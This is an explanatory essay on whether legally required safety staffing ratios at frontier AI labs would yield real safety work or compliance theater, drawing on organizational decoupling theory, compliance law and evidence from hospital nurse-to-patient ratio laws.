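# Mandated safety staffing in AI labs: real safety work or compliance theater

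## What a required safety staffing ratio would be, and where AI labs stand

A required safety staffing ratio is a legal minimum for the share of an AI lab's workforce that works on safety. AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Safety staff are people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm those models could do. Some test whether a model can help a novice build a weapon. Others study why models deceive people, or build software that monitors models in use.

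None of the main laws on advanced AI sets a safety staffing ratio, but other industries have long had similar requirements, such as minimum numbers of nurses per patient. The standard objection is that an employer can fill the required posts without changing its decisions or the risks it takes, which is usually called compliance theater.

### Four ways to write the number

The simplest rule would require a lab to meet a minimum ratio, S/N ≥ m, where S is the number of safety staff, N is the number of all staff and m is the minimum set by law. Lawmakers could instead count only research staff in N, and the choice matters. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, of whom 120 work on safety. Safety staff make up 3% of the workforce and 12% of the researchers. If the lab then hires 2,000 salespeople, the share of the workforce falls to 2%, even though the models and the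 people checking them are the same. The share of researchers stays at 12%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI within about a year. A required safety staffing ratio based on total headcount would make a lab add safety staff whenever it added salespeople. That makes some sense if more customers mean more misuse, but very little if the main danger comes from training runs.

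A rule could also measure safety spending as a share of all research and development spending. This would include contractors, equipment and outside grants, which a headcount misses, but the lab's accountants would decide which expenses count as safety. Or a rule could measure the computing power a lab gives to safety experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a training method makes them deceptive, and a lab could triple its safety team without giving it enough computing power to run one large experiment. Headcount will also become a less useful measure as models take over research tasks from people.

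### Inputs, management and results

All four versions fix an input, but a government has other options. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government steps in. The government can prescribe equipment or a method while the firm is at work, or limit what comes out at the end, such as tons of a pollutant. It can also step in at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for them and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer call this third approach management-based regulation. In food safety, one of their cases, a plant has to find the points in its process where contamination could enter and set controls there.

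A staffing ratio is most like prescribed equipment, since the government picks a means (people) and sets the amount. Coglianese and Lazer thought plans worked better where firms differ too much for one prescribed means to suit them all and the regulator cannot readily measure the result. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, which counts against a uniform ratio. But plans have an obvious weakness, because the firm that writes the plan also decides how much to demand of itself.

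Rules on results avoid both problems in principle. They require a lab to pass a test before it releases a model, or to pay for the harm the model does, and let the lab decide how to meet the requirement. In practice, tests miss things, and liability applies only after the harm is done. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, rests on the point that checking afterwards is useless when a single failure would be irreversible. The best reason to care about inputs such as staffing is that they are in place before anything goes wrong.

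### When safety work counts as real

Whether a staffing ratio does any good depends on what the added people change. One way to test whether safety staff do real safety work is to ask whether any decision on training, release, safeguards or spending would have been different without them.

Suppose a lab's evaluators find that a model due for release gives working advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, and managers delay the release for three weeks while engineers build a filter. The evaluators' work passes the test because the model would otherwise have been released on schedule with no filter. Now suppose a team of forty at another lab writes a long and competent risk report, but the executives receive it after they have announced the launch date. They publish the report and launch on schedule. Even if the team worked hard and its findings were true, its work fails the test because it did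 not change the launch.

The test is too harsh when applied to a single launch. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong leaves the launch date alone, but would have moved it if the result had been bad. Engineers who expect a serious check may also fix a problem early, so the check finds nothing. It makes more sense to apply the test to a series of decisions, such as all of a lab's releases over two years, and ask whether the safety staff changed any of them, for example by moving a launch date after an evaluation or by requesting a safeguard that was then added. The test doesn't count staff, so a team of five whose findings can delay a launch may pass when a team of five hundred fails.

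### The numbers people have proposed

The best-known figure is one third. In October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent academics published a paper urging companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use. The signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, Insurance Journal reported. Because the paper requested a share of funding, it is not quite a precedent for a staffing mandate, though people sometimes cite it as one. The academics wanted governments to regulate results by making companies legally liable for harms from frontier systems that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

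Most later proposals that specify a number apply it to computing power instead of money. The most detailed comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It would have the US government require labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, starting near 5% and rising to perhaps 25%, or to donate that computing power to outside safety nonprofits. A lab could label ordinary research as safety research, and a regulator who knows less than the lab would struggle to prove otherwise, because most research is probably a mixture of both. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that auditors instead check whether the lab has published the results and, with limited exceptions, the code of everything it runs on the safety share. A lab that used the share to make its models more capable would then be funding research that its competitors could use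 for free.

Its proposers concede that labs would keep their best code out of anything they had to publish, and that safety research would drift away from the models that matter. They suggest starting at only 5% for a related reason, which is that little harm would follow even if labs in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The 25% version is part of a much larger plan, which would also require labs to spend 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving only 5% for building more capable models. The 25% figure therefore shouldn't be read on its own as a finding about how much safety research is enough.

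A staffing rule could use the same method and count only people whose work the lab publishes. This would catch some relabeling, but it would also exclude people who test unreleased models or guard against theft, because a lab should keep much of their work secret.

Other figures have weaker support. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), takes its 25% from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes into safety, and ties it to a score on an index of AI capability. The think tank IFP would not set a fixed share. Once automated AI research passed a risk threshold, policy would push resources out of it and toward wider use of existing AI or research that makes the automation safer. A California bill of December 2026 would instead limit the share of computing power that the largest labs can devote to AI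 that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), so a lab could comply without adding any safety researchers.

Another proposal would reward safety spending rather than require it. In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began lobbying Republicans in Congress for a 25% tax credit on investment in AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on that research than in the previous year and publish its findings. Axios reported that the group chose a tax break because Republicans had almost no interest in new rules for the industry and a credit stood a better chance. Because the credit would depend on increased spending, a lab that had neglected safety could claim it as easily as one that had not. Labs could also choose to do nothing. But the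 credit would give them a financial reason to spend more on safety without anyone having to defend a particular minimum.

By August 2026 the same group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was asking for much more. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the federal government set binding minimum standards for each lab's safety plan and use its own examiners to check that the lab follows them. Each lab would name an officer responsible for the plan and disclose every quarter how much of its computing power goes to AI systems doing research on their own. The proposal includes no minimum for safety staff, even though the politics had become friendlier to regulation.

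### What the law asks now

The closest thing to a staffing duty is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least its chapter on safety and security. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), by Miles Kodama and Michael Chen of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, signatories must resource their risk management teams appropriately and keep them independent. They must also give evaluation teams adequate computing power, staff and engineering support. The Code's drafters recommended that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before its release, but they set no number for staff.

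A regulator applying that word can ask whether a safety team is able to do its job, which is a better test than any staffing ratio. The word also gives a lab plenty of room to argue that its team is able to.

American state law contains less about safety staffing. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. The law protects risk staff who report dangers but lets the lab decide how many to employ. A staffing ratio would bind a lab only if the lab wrote one into its framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law but requires more detailed frameworks and gives labs 72 hours to report incidents, where California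 generally allows 15 days.

This closely matches Coglianese and Lazer's management-based regulation, and it has become the norm. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and found four duties common to all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that passed mirrored what companies already did, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a quota. Illinois has gone somewhat further than California and New York by requiring outside evaluation of models. Even so, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

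Alexander Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot initiative, is meant to regulate labs heavily, but its provisions on registration, protection plans and certification set no minimum for safety staff. They let a company reduce harm by any effective method. The initiative would create a state commission that could delay a lab's next model for up to 180 days if the lab's protections were materially worse than a competitor's. Employee numbers matter mainly in deciding which companies the measure covers. One of its size criteria is more than 500 people worldwide in AI "research, development, safety, or deployment", which counts safety researchers and product engineers alike. The commission could perhaps bring staffing in later, since it would certify labs against the best practices that any lab had shown to be feasible, and a large safety team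 might qualify as one.

The debate in Washington moved quickly toward testing in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. By early December three serious bills were in circulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a program of model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They mention no staffing minimum in any of the bills. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, grew out of an outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan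 AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside the labs and let a federal agency limit the inputs that go into frontier models and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". An agency could conceivably use the oversight clause to require staff, though the clause is evidently aimed at research that AI systems carry out alone.

A law might also push labs to hire more safety staff without requiring a set number. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were discussing a "duty of care" in September under which the commerce secretary could ask labs to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company's lawyers would want to point to a large safety department as proof.

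### How many safety staff the labs have

Nobody outside the labs knows how many of their employees work on safety. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, opens by saying that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson called the underlying tally a rough estimate, and the column's opening gives no total. The figures in circulation come second-hand from a short summary on a news-curation site, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which puts full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%.

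The division is right (373 over 11,000 is 3.4%), but the inputs deserve little weight. The same summary warns that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" is undefined. A count that included research on making models follow human intentions, attempts to break a model's safeguards, moderation of abusive users and policy work could be several times higher than a count of research staff alone. The average also hides large differences between labs. Mentat cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI; if those match Olson's own tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. The figure is also dated, because OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice president in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places that change in a long line of safety departures and disbanded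 teams. After such a merger, the same person can count as a safety researcher or simply as a researcher, depending on who is counting.

The 3.4% figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude, but that is enough for a rough calculation. Suppose a law set the minimum at 10% of all staff, and treat the four labs as one company with 373 safety staff among 11,000 employees. Reaching 10% by hiring alone would take about 810 more safety staff, because every hire also enlarges the total. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the whole field of technical AI safety, inside and outside the labs, at the equivalent of 604 full-time people. The two counts define the work differently, but a rule of that size would clearly have labs competing for a very small pool of qualified people or training new ones quickly. The labs could also reach 10% without hiring anyone, by relabeling 727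 existing employees as safety staff.

### The argument for a ratio and the argument against

The case in favor runs like this:

1. Labs compete on the power of their models, and most of the benefit of one lab's safety work goes to other people, so each lab spends less on safety than the public would want.
2. A minimum that binds every lab takes away most of the disadvantage of spending more.
3. A regulator can check a headcount against payroll records far more easily than it can check whether a model is safe.
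4. Some of the added staff would change decisions.
5. Therefore a ratio would produce more real safety work.

The heads of two leading labs have lent support to the premise about competition. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged caution amid fears that the industry was racing ahead of its safety measures, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Executives have their own reasons to want rules that bind their rivals, but their complaint is consistent with the incentive the premise describes. The second premise holds only for labs the law covers, and an American ratio would not bind a Chinese lab. The third is half true, because payroll records can establish how many people a lab employs but not how many of them do safety work. The AI Futures Project thought a regulator would struggle to draw the same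 line for computing power.

The case against is shorter:

1. A ratio counts people in a category and does not measure what they change.
2. The lab decides whom to put in the category, what they work on and whether anyone has to listen to them.
3. A lab under competitive pressure will tend to comply in the way that costs it least, and the cheapest way leaves its launch dates and budgets alone.
4. Therefore a lab can meet the ratio in full and do no more real safety work than before.

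This argument shows that a ratio can fail, but not that it usually would, because the third premise assumes that everyone in a lab wants the same thing. Some managers want more safety work but lose arguments over budgets, and a legal minimum would strengthen their case. People hired to fill a quota may still take the job seriously.

Supporters argue that competition makes the rule necessary, while critics argue that it would lead labs to evade the rule. A critic who thinks competitive pressure is strong enough to defeat a ratio can hardly also claim that labs would spend enough on safety without government intervention. The real disagreement is over whether some of the added staff would change decisions. No AI lab has yet worked under such a rule, so the best evidence comes from organizations that had to create departments they had not asked for.

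## Why organizations create departments that change little

The standard sociological account of departments that have little to do with how the work gets done begins with Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Earlier theorists mostly assumed that a firm's formal structure, meaning the departments, posts and procedures on its organization chart, existed to coordinate the work. But researchers who went inside organizations kept finding that people broke the written rules, didn't carry out decisions and made evaluations too vague to guide anyone. Meyer and Rowan tried to explain why organizations kept adding formal structure anyway.

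### Structures built for outsiders

Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations depend on outsiders, such as investors, customers, courts and regulators, who often can't judge the work itself. These outsiders look instead for the features they expect a competent organization to have. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the features work. An organization that ignores them looks negligent, while one that meets them finds it easier to raise money and defend its conduct, even if a department created to meet them improves nothing.

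Safety departments are among their examples. Once laws, unions and public opinion made workplace safety a proper concern of business, firms needed safety rules and a safety department to avoid charges of negligence. A No Smoking sign helped firms avoid such charges even if nobody enforced it.

When an expected structure gets in the way of the work, an organization would lose support by refusing to adopt it or by admitting that it is for show. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations usually keep the structure and let the work carry on separately, which they call decoupling. Managers hand the activity to professionals without supervising them closely, set vague goals, stop collecting data on results and turn inspections into a formality. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore their own cure rates.

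Suppose an AI lab sets up a safety department of eighty people after a scandal. The department's stated goal is "responsible development", and no result could show that it had failed to meet that goal. The department counts the reports it writes, but nobody records whether a product team changed anything after reading one. Product managers are polite to the safety staff but set launch dates without involving them.

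A safety department can change little without anyone at the lab lying. Meyer and Rowan stress that decoupling depends on good faith. The staff believe in their work, the executives assume that professionals are doing it properly, and outsiders accept the department at face value because inspecting it would be awkward and expensive. The term "compliance theater" suggests deliberate pretense, but an investigator who looks only for cynical emails will probably miss most decoupling.

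Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where buyers can easily judge the product, and more in places like schools and research units, where they can't. An AI lab has both kinds of output. A customer can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code, but almost nobody can tell whether it would help to cause a rare disaster. If they are right, a lab will manage its product more closely than its safety work. But Meyer and Rowan only illustrated their propositions and didn't test them with data.

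### Why firms in one field come to look alike

In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained how such structures spread until the organizations in a field resemble each other. Governments and funders force some changes. Firms also copy respected competitors when nobody knows what works, because copying is easy to defend. Professionals with the same training bring the same idea of a proper department to each employer.

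AI labs are susceptible to all three influences. If a law set a minimum safety staffing ratio, labs would probably hire from each other and copy whichever department the regulator approved first. Their organization charts might soon look much the same, but that similarity would be very little evidence of what work the departments do.

For *Decoupling revisited* (2012), Bromley, Hwang and Powell interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of these nonprofits, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some leaders believed fervently in planning, while others never put their plans into practice. The paper also cites research on the global spread of stock exchanges, which found decoupling more likely where coercion had driven adoption. That is a bad sign for any mandate, although a national stock exchange is very different from a safety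 team.

Corporate compliance departments, which are meant to keep employees within the law, seem to have spread in a similar way. In *Cultures of Compliance*, Langevoort (2017) describes their practices as passing from firm to firm more through pressure to conform than through hard evidence. He quotes a compliance officer who admitted not knowing whether the firm's program worked but added, "We do know we have a program in size." A safety staffing ratio would also measure the size of a lab's safety program rather than whether it works.

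### Vague laws and the courts

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, used these ideas in 1992 to explain how employers had responded to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because having them signals attention to the law, whether or not they change anything. Some did have an effect, but an employer could adopt one and still let managers hire and promote much as before.

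In later work, Edelman and colleagues extended the argument to the courts. Judges had to decide what compliance meant, and they relied on procedures that employers had already adopted, so employers in effect helped to write the standard that judges applied to them. Over time, judges came to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence of fair treatment, often without looking hard at how it worked. In 1998, for instance, the US Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment suits if they had taken reasonable care and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure. Having such a procedure became the usual way to show reasonable care.

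Something similar may already be happening with AI, since the state laws that passed mostly mirrored what the labs were doing.

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued more broadly in 2003 that American law was encouraging what she called cosmetic compliance. It rewarded companies for codes of conduct, training and internal reporting systems, with little evidence that any of these reduced misconduct. A company knows far more about its own program than a judge does, so it has a reason to buy the cheapest one that looks convincing, and lawyers and consultants have a reason to sell it. Krawiec expected weak programs to harm the public both by shielding companies from liability and by wasting companies' money.

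Langevoort explains why governments still push for such programs. In theory, a company facing a penalty equal to the harm it causes would set up a good compliance program on its own, but real penalties are often much lower. He cites an estimate that the average penalty for foreign bribery is nine times too small to offset the expected gains, given how rarely the authorities catch it. Requiring compliance work directly is then a second-best remedy.

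Under a mandated staffing ratio, a lab that doesn't bear the full cost of the harm it might do still has little financial reason to use its required safety staff well. The ratio could even reduce what the lab pays for an accident, if its lawyers could tell a court that 12% of its employees worked on safety when the law required only 10%. Lawmakers could block that defense by stating that meeting the ratio is no evidence of reasonable care.

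All of this assumes, as research on decoupling usually does, that the people who write the rules want real change. *Do policymakers mean what they say?* disputes that assumption and argues that policymakers are often putting on a performance themselves. A minimum safety-staffing ratio would be easy to announce and to report as met, so lawmakers could be satisfied with it for reasons that have little to do with safety.

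### What a number settles

Edelman's account depends on vague law, and a ratio is precise, though only about the share of staff in safety roles. If the minimum is 10%, a lab at 4% is breaking the law, and a token office of three people won't meet the requirement. The ratio also makes a purely symbolic department expensive, and executives who are paying for several hundred specialists may start to ask what they are getting for the money.

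A law that set a staffing ratio would still be vague about the things that worry the ratio's critics, including which jobs count and whether anyone has to listen to the safety staff. In one respect, a ratio could be worse than a vague standard such as the EU Code's demand for appropriate resources. Once a lab had hired enough people, it could stop asking whether they had enough time and access to test a model. A law could avoid this by requiring both the ratio and appropriate resources.

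Some evidence suggests that numerical goals influence employers even when employers miss them. From 1971, the US government required its contractors to write affirmative action plans with numerical goals for employing women and minorities. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) reports that Jonathan Leonard studied 3,091 contractors with such plans and found that the goals had positive effects on hiring, although they were far too optimistic and almost no employer reached them. But those goals measured the result the government wanted, more women and black workers in jobs, while a safety staffing ratio measures only an input.

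### Two ways for a department to fail

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, people carry out a practice in earnest, but it doesn't serve its purpose. They argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more serious problem because modern organizations face so much pressure to show that they follow their policies.

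Suppose a lab's policy requires the safety department to review every model before release. The department has sixty people and a detailed procedure, but engineers send over the finished model on the morning of the launch, and the reviewers sign a form without reviewing the model. An inspector could discover this in an afternoon by comparing the dates on the forms with the launch dates.

A second lab does everything its policy requires and would pass an inspection against that policy. Reviewers get each model for four weeks and run three hundred tests, and engineers fix whatever fails. But the tests are short conversations, while the real danger comes from models that work alone for days with access to other computers. The reviewers are busy and conscientious, but the risk is about the same as it would be without them.

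Bromley and Powell expect that when nobody can tell whether a practice serves its purpose, the organization's structure becomes more complicated, it reforms itself endlessly, and it diverts resources from its main goals. In the second lab, the department might add a unit to track test results, rewrite the test list every quarter, and take engineers away from studying long-running models. To outsiders, all of this would look like a growing commitment to safety.

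Strict rules can make means-ends decoupling worse. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, examined voluntary sustainability standards, where it is hard to see what producers do or what effect it has. Strict, uniform rules in such a field increase compliance but rarely suit every local situation, so more firms comply without achieving the goal. AI safety is at least as hard to observe. A uniform staffing ratio might get labs to hire real safety staff while drawing them toward the work easiest to count as safety. Wijen's argument is conceptual and does not estimate the size of this problem.

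Palermo, Power and Ashby (2016), in *Navigating Institutional Complexity*, studied a similar case in British finance. After the financial crisis, regulators wanted firms to improve their "risk culture", a term nobody could define precisely. From 2012 to 2015, the researchers followed the people given this task. Some favored judging culture from many everyday decisions, such as how a firm approved new products. Others favored standard procedures that produced evidence for an auditor. By the end of the study, the standard procedures were clearly dominant, largely because the first approach was hard to make visible.

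Palermo and colleagues report that the firms' goals changed along with their methods, and the emphasis moved from caution back toward taking opportunities. A safety department's goals could change too, though the invented labs don't illustrate this. If the department can measure only some risks, people in the lab may gradually come to mean only those risks when they call a model safe.

### When the structure became real

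A staffing rule may still be worthwhile, because some formal structures do end up governing the work. Tim Hallett described one case in a 2010 study of an urban elementary school. The school was officially committed to holding teachers accountable, but teachers had been running their classrooms much as they liked. A new principal began to enforce this commitment by watching lessons closely and demanding consistent methods, a change Hallett called recoupling. It threw the school into turmoil, as teachers lost their sense of how to do their jobs and organized against the principal.

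One school can't show how often this happens, but the case suggests that a rule requiring safety staff to approve each release at an AI lab might go unenforced for years and still give a new chief executive, or a frightened board, something to enforce. It also suggests that enforcement is likely to cause fights, so a lab whose safety rules have never annoyed anyone may not be applying them.

Tighter inspection doesn't guarantee that a rule changes everyday practice. In a study of state-mandated teacher evaluations, Duncan describes principals who let teachers put on a "dog and pony show" for the formal observation, and sometimes helped them do it. The observed lesson followed district policy even though everyday teaching did not. The principals wanted to spare their teachers stress, a kinder motive than theorists usually assume.

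The best large-scale test is Kalev and colleagues' study of whether diversity measures worked. They combined workforce reports that 708 private American workplaces filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace adopted any of seven diversity measures. They then compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a measure, adjusting for factors such as size, pool of workers and general trends. This removes the effect of fixed differences between employers, such as a long-standing commitment to diversity.

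The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed once a measure was in place. The odds are the share of managers from a group divided by the share from outside it. "None" means no statistically significant change.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
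| Affirmative action plan | +9% | none | +4% |
| Diversity training | none | −7% | none |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | none | −8% |
| Networking programs | +8% | none | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | none | +24% | none |

The top three measures make a person or group responsible for progress, and they worked more consistently than the other four, which try to change managers' attitudes or help individual workers. Training and mentoring also did better for some groups in workplaces where someone was responsible for progress. Kalev and colleagues take this as support for the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an organization pursuing a special goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. These specialists are meant to close the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan's department hides.

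The gains were real but small. Full-time diversity staff raised black men's share of management from about 2.1% to 2.4%, and white women's from 15.7% to 17.1%. Employers could have faked some of this just by giving people managerial titles, as critics suspected in the 1970s, but excluding workplaces with sudden jumps in their numbers did not change the results.

The most telling result for a staffing ratio is that full-time diversity staff made less difference for black workers at employers with federal contracts. At employers without contracts, these staff raised the odds by about 23% for black women and 27% for black men, compared with only about 8% and 10% at contractors. For white women there was no significant difference between the two groups of employers. Affirmative action rules required contractors to put someone in charge who had "authority, resources, support of and access to top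 management". Perhaps contractors already had a responsible officer, so extra staff added less, or perhaps staff in a regulated firm spent more of their time on paperwork. The study can't separate the two explanations.

Becoming a contractor did not by itself increase the representation of any of the three groups. But government compliance reviews, which about a third of the contractors had faced, raised the odds by about 8% for both white women and black men. The reviews seem to have mattered more than being subject to the rules. Discrimination lawsuits helped all three groups.

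The study doesn't support a staffing ratio, for two reasons. It recorded whether a workplace had any full-time diversity staff but not how many, so it can't show that a larger department does more. Diversity staff also had a countable outcome, because employers reported their managers' race and sex to the government every year, while safety staff in an AI lab have no comparable measure.

### What the theory predicts

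The theory makes predictions that the record of other industries, and of the labs themselves, can test.

1. Extra staff should matter most when they do the protective work themselves. A nurse added to a ward cares for patients directly, but a safety researcher reduces risk only if someone else acts on the findings. Minimum numbers of nurses should therefore do more good than mandated risk departments.
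2. Departments should do better against frequent, countable harms than against rare disasters. A bank's risk staff should be more successful at cutting routine losses than at preventing the very large loss that comes once in a generation.
3. Staff should lose influence as the stakes for the business rise. Decoupling is most likely, in Boxenbaum's review, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, when outside demands conflict with the work or with each other. Safety teams should win extra tests and small fixes more often than they delay an important launch.
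4. Authority should matter more than numbers. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed large American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares, and found that firms were more likely to leave the plans on paper where top executives had power over the board. A small safety team that can go to an independent board should outperform a large one that answers to the head of product.
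5. Inspecting the work should help, while counting the staff should not. Announced inspections may produce staged performances, so surprise visits and access to everyday records should reveal more.
6. Departments that a law forces on firms should start out weaker than departments of the same size that firms chose to create. They may grow stronger if a new leader, an accident or a lawsuit gives someone a reason to enforce the rules.

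The strongest evidence against the theory would be a mandated department with only advisory powers that reduced serious harm just by adding staff, without gaining new authority or having its work inspected.

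## What staffing ratios did in hospitals, nursing homes and other industries

A required staffing ratio is most likely to work in nursing, because an extra nurse looks after patients directly. Hospitals also keep records of what happens to those patients. Older research had often linked more nurses to fewer deaths, but almost all the studies in one major review compared hospitals at a single point in time, according to *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, a 2021 overview of the field. Such comparisons can't show that the nurses made the difference, since a hospital with plenty of nurses may also have more money or healthier patients. A law that sets a minimum is a better test because it makes some hospitals hire nurses they otherwise wouldn't have.

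### California's hospital ratios

Before setting staffing ratios, California tried a softer rule, requiring each hospital from 1996 to file a plan for how many nurses and aides a unit would have, based on how sick its patients were. The plans seem to have done little to constrain hospitals, as Raja notes in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?* (2023), partly because each hospital wrote its own. California's law on frontier AI similarly has labs write the safety frameworks they must follow.

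In 1999, after several failed attempts led by the state's main nurses' union, California passed a law requiring fixed nurse-to-patient ratios in hospitals. General medical and surgical wards had to have at least one nurse for every six patients at all times from January 2004, and one for every five from January 2005.

Raja studied 212 hospitals, some of which already had enough nurses while others had to hire. Raja counted a hospital as having enough if it averaged at least one nurse per four patients. This was a little stricter than the legal minimum of one per five, because a hospital that only just averaged one per five would break the rule on busy shifts. Raja then compared how much each group changed after the state announced the final ratios in 2003. This comparison cancels out anything that affected every hospital in California equally, such as a general rise in nurses' pay.

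The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law. Raja found that their staffing had followed similar trends before the law. Intensive care units provided a further check, because they had been under their own ratio since the 1970s and the new law did not raise it. Most measures there showed no effect.

At hospitals that had been below the line, nursing time rose by 58 minutes per patient per day, or about 21%, after adjusting for how sick the patients were. About two thirds of the increase came from registered nurses. The rest came from licensed vocational nurses, who may train for only a year and earned much less per hour. Without the adjustment, the increase was 36 minutes, and more than half of it came from vocational nurses. The registered nurses hospitals hired also seem to have been younger and more recently licensed. Their average pay at these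 hospitals fell by 3.3% relative to the other group, although the wage bill per patient day rose by 9%.

Hospitals also closed an average of 16 out of 118 beds, or 14%, in the affected wards soon after the law took effect. Many of these beds had been empty, and a larger share of the remaining beds were in use afterwards. Raja could not establish whether hospitals turned any patients away.

Raja judged the quality of care by looking at heart-attack patients. Their stays became about seven hours (5%) shorter, and the share readmitted within 30 days did not change. If hospitals with fewer beds had been sending people home too early, more of them should have returned, so Raja concludes that patients recovered faster because each day's care was better. Deaths in the hospital did not change either, but most of them happen in intensive care, where the law had changed nothing.

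Earlier studies of the same law found mixed effects on quality or none, but they followed hospitals only until 2006, while Raja's patient records run to 2008. Heart-attack stays were 2.6% shorter in the first year, a difference small enough to be chance, and 6.9% shorter after three years. This fits Bartel and colleagues' earlier finding that nurses get better results as they gain experience in a particular hospital unit, and that experience gained elsewhere doesn't help. A ward full of new nurses would therefore take time to improve.

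The earlier studies also measured different outcomes, including infections and pressure sores, so the longer follow-up may not be the whole explanation. Raja's evidence on quality comes from a single illness. The evidence on staffing is stronger because several research teams have found that California's hospitals added nurses.

### Who obeyed

California's hospitals mostly complied even though the state set no specific fines for breaking the ratios until 2020. In 2006 only seven of the 212 hospitals Raja studied fell below the minimum on average, though others must have missed it on some shifts. Unions encouraged nurses to report shortfalls to the state, which could issue a public citation, and Raja suggests that hospitals feared damage to their reputations.

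Compliance with other legal minimums has been worse. South Korea requires two nurses for every five patients, which is low by international standards. Only 63% of its larger hospitals met this requirement in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*. In the United States, federal rules require nursing homes with more than 120 beds to employ at least one qualified social worker. Frahm and Paek found that nearly 12% of these homes did not comply in 2003.

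Everyone on a ward notices when it is short of nurses, including the nurses who have to do the extra work. A missing social worker is probably easier to overlook, and a missing safety researcher at an AI lab is probably even easier to overlook.

### Lower death rates in Queensland

The most favorable results come from Queensland, Australia, which introduced ratios in selected hospitals in 2016. The minimum on day shifts was one nurse to four patients, according to India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that treated similar patients but had no required ratio. The study used the records of about 490,000 patients from 2016 and 2018 and surveys of about 17,000 nurses.

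The odds that a patient died within 30 days fell by 11% at the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% at the comparison hospitals, though that rise could have been chance. Readmissions within a week rose by 6% at the comparison hospitals but stayed level where the ratios applied. Stays got shorter in both groups, but by about 5% more under the ratios. McHugh and colleagues estimated that the savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

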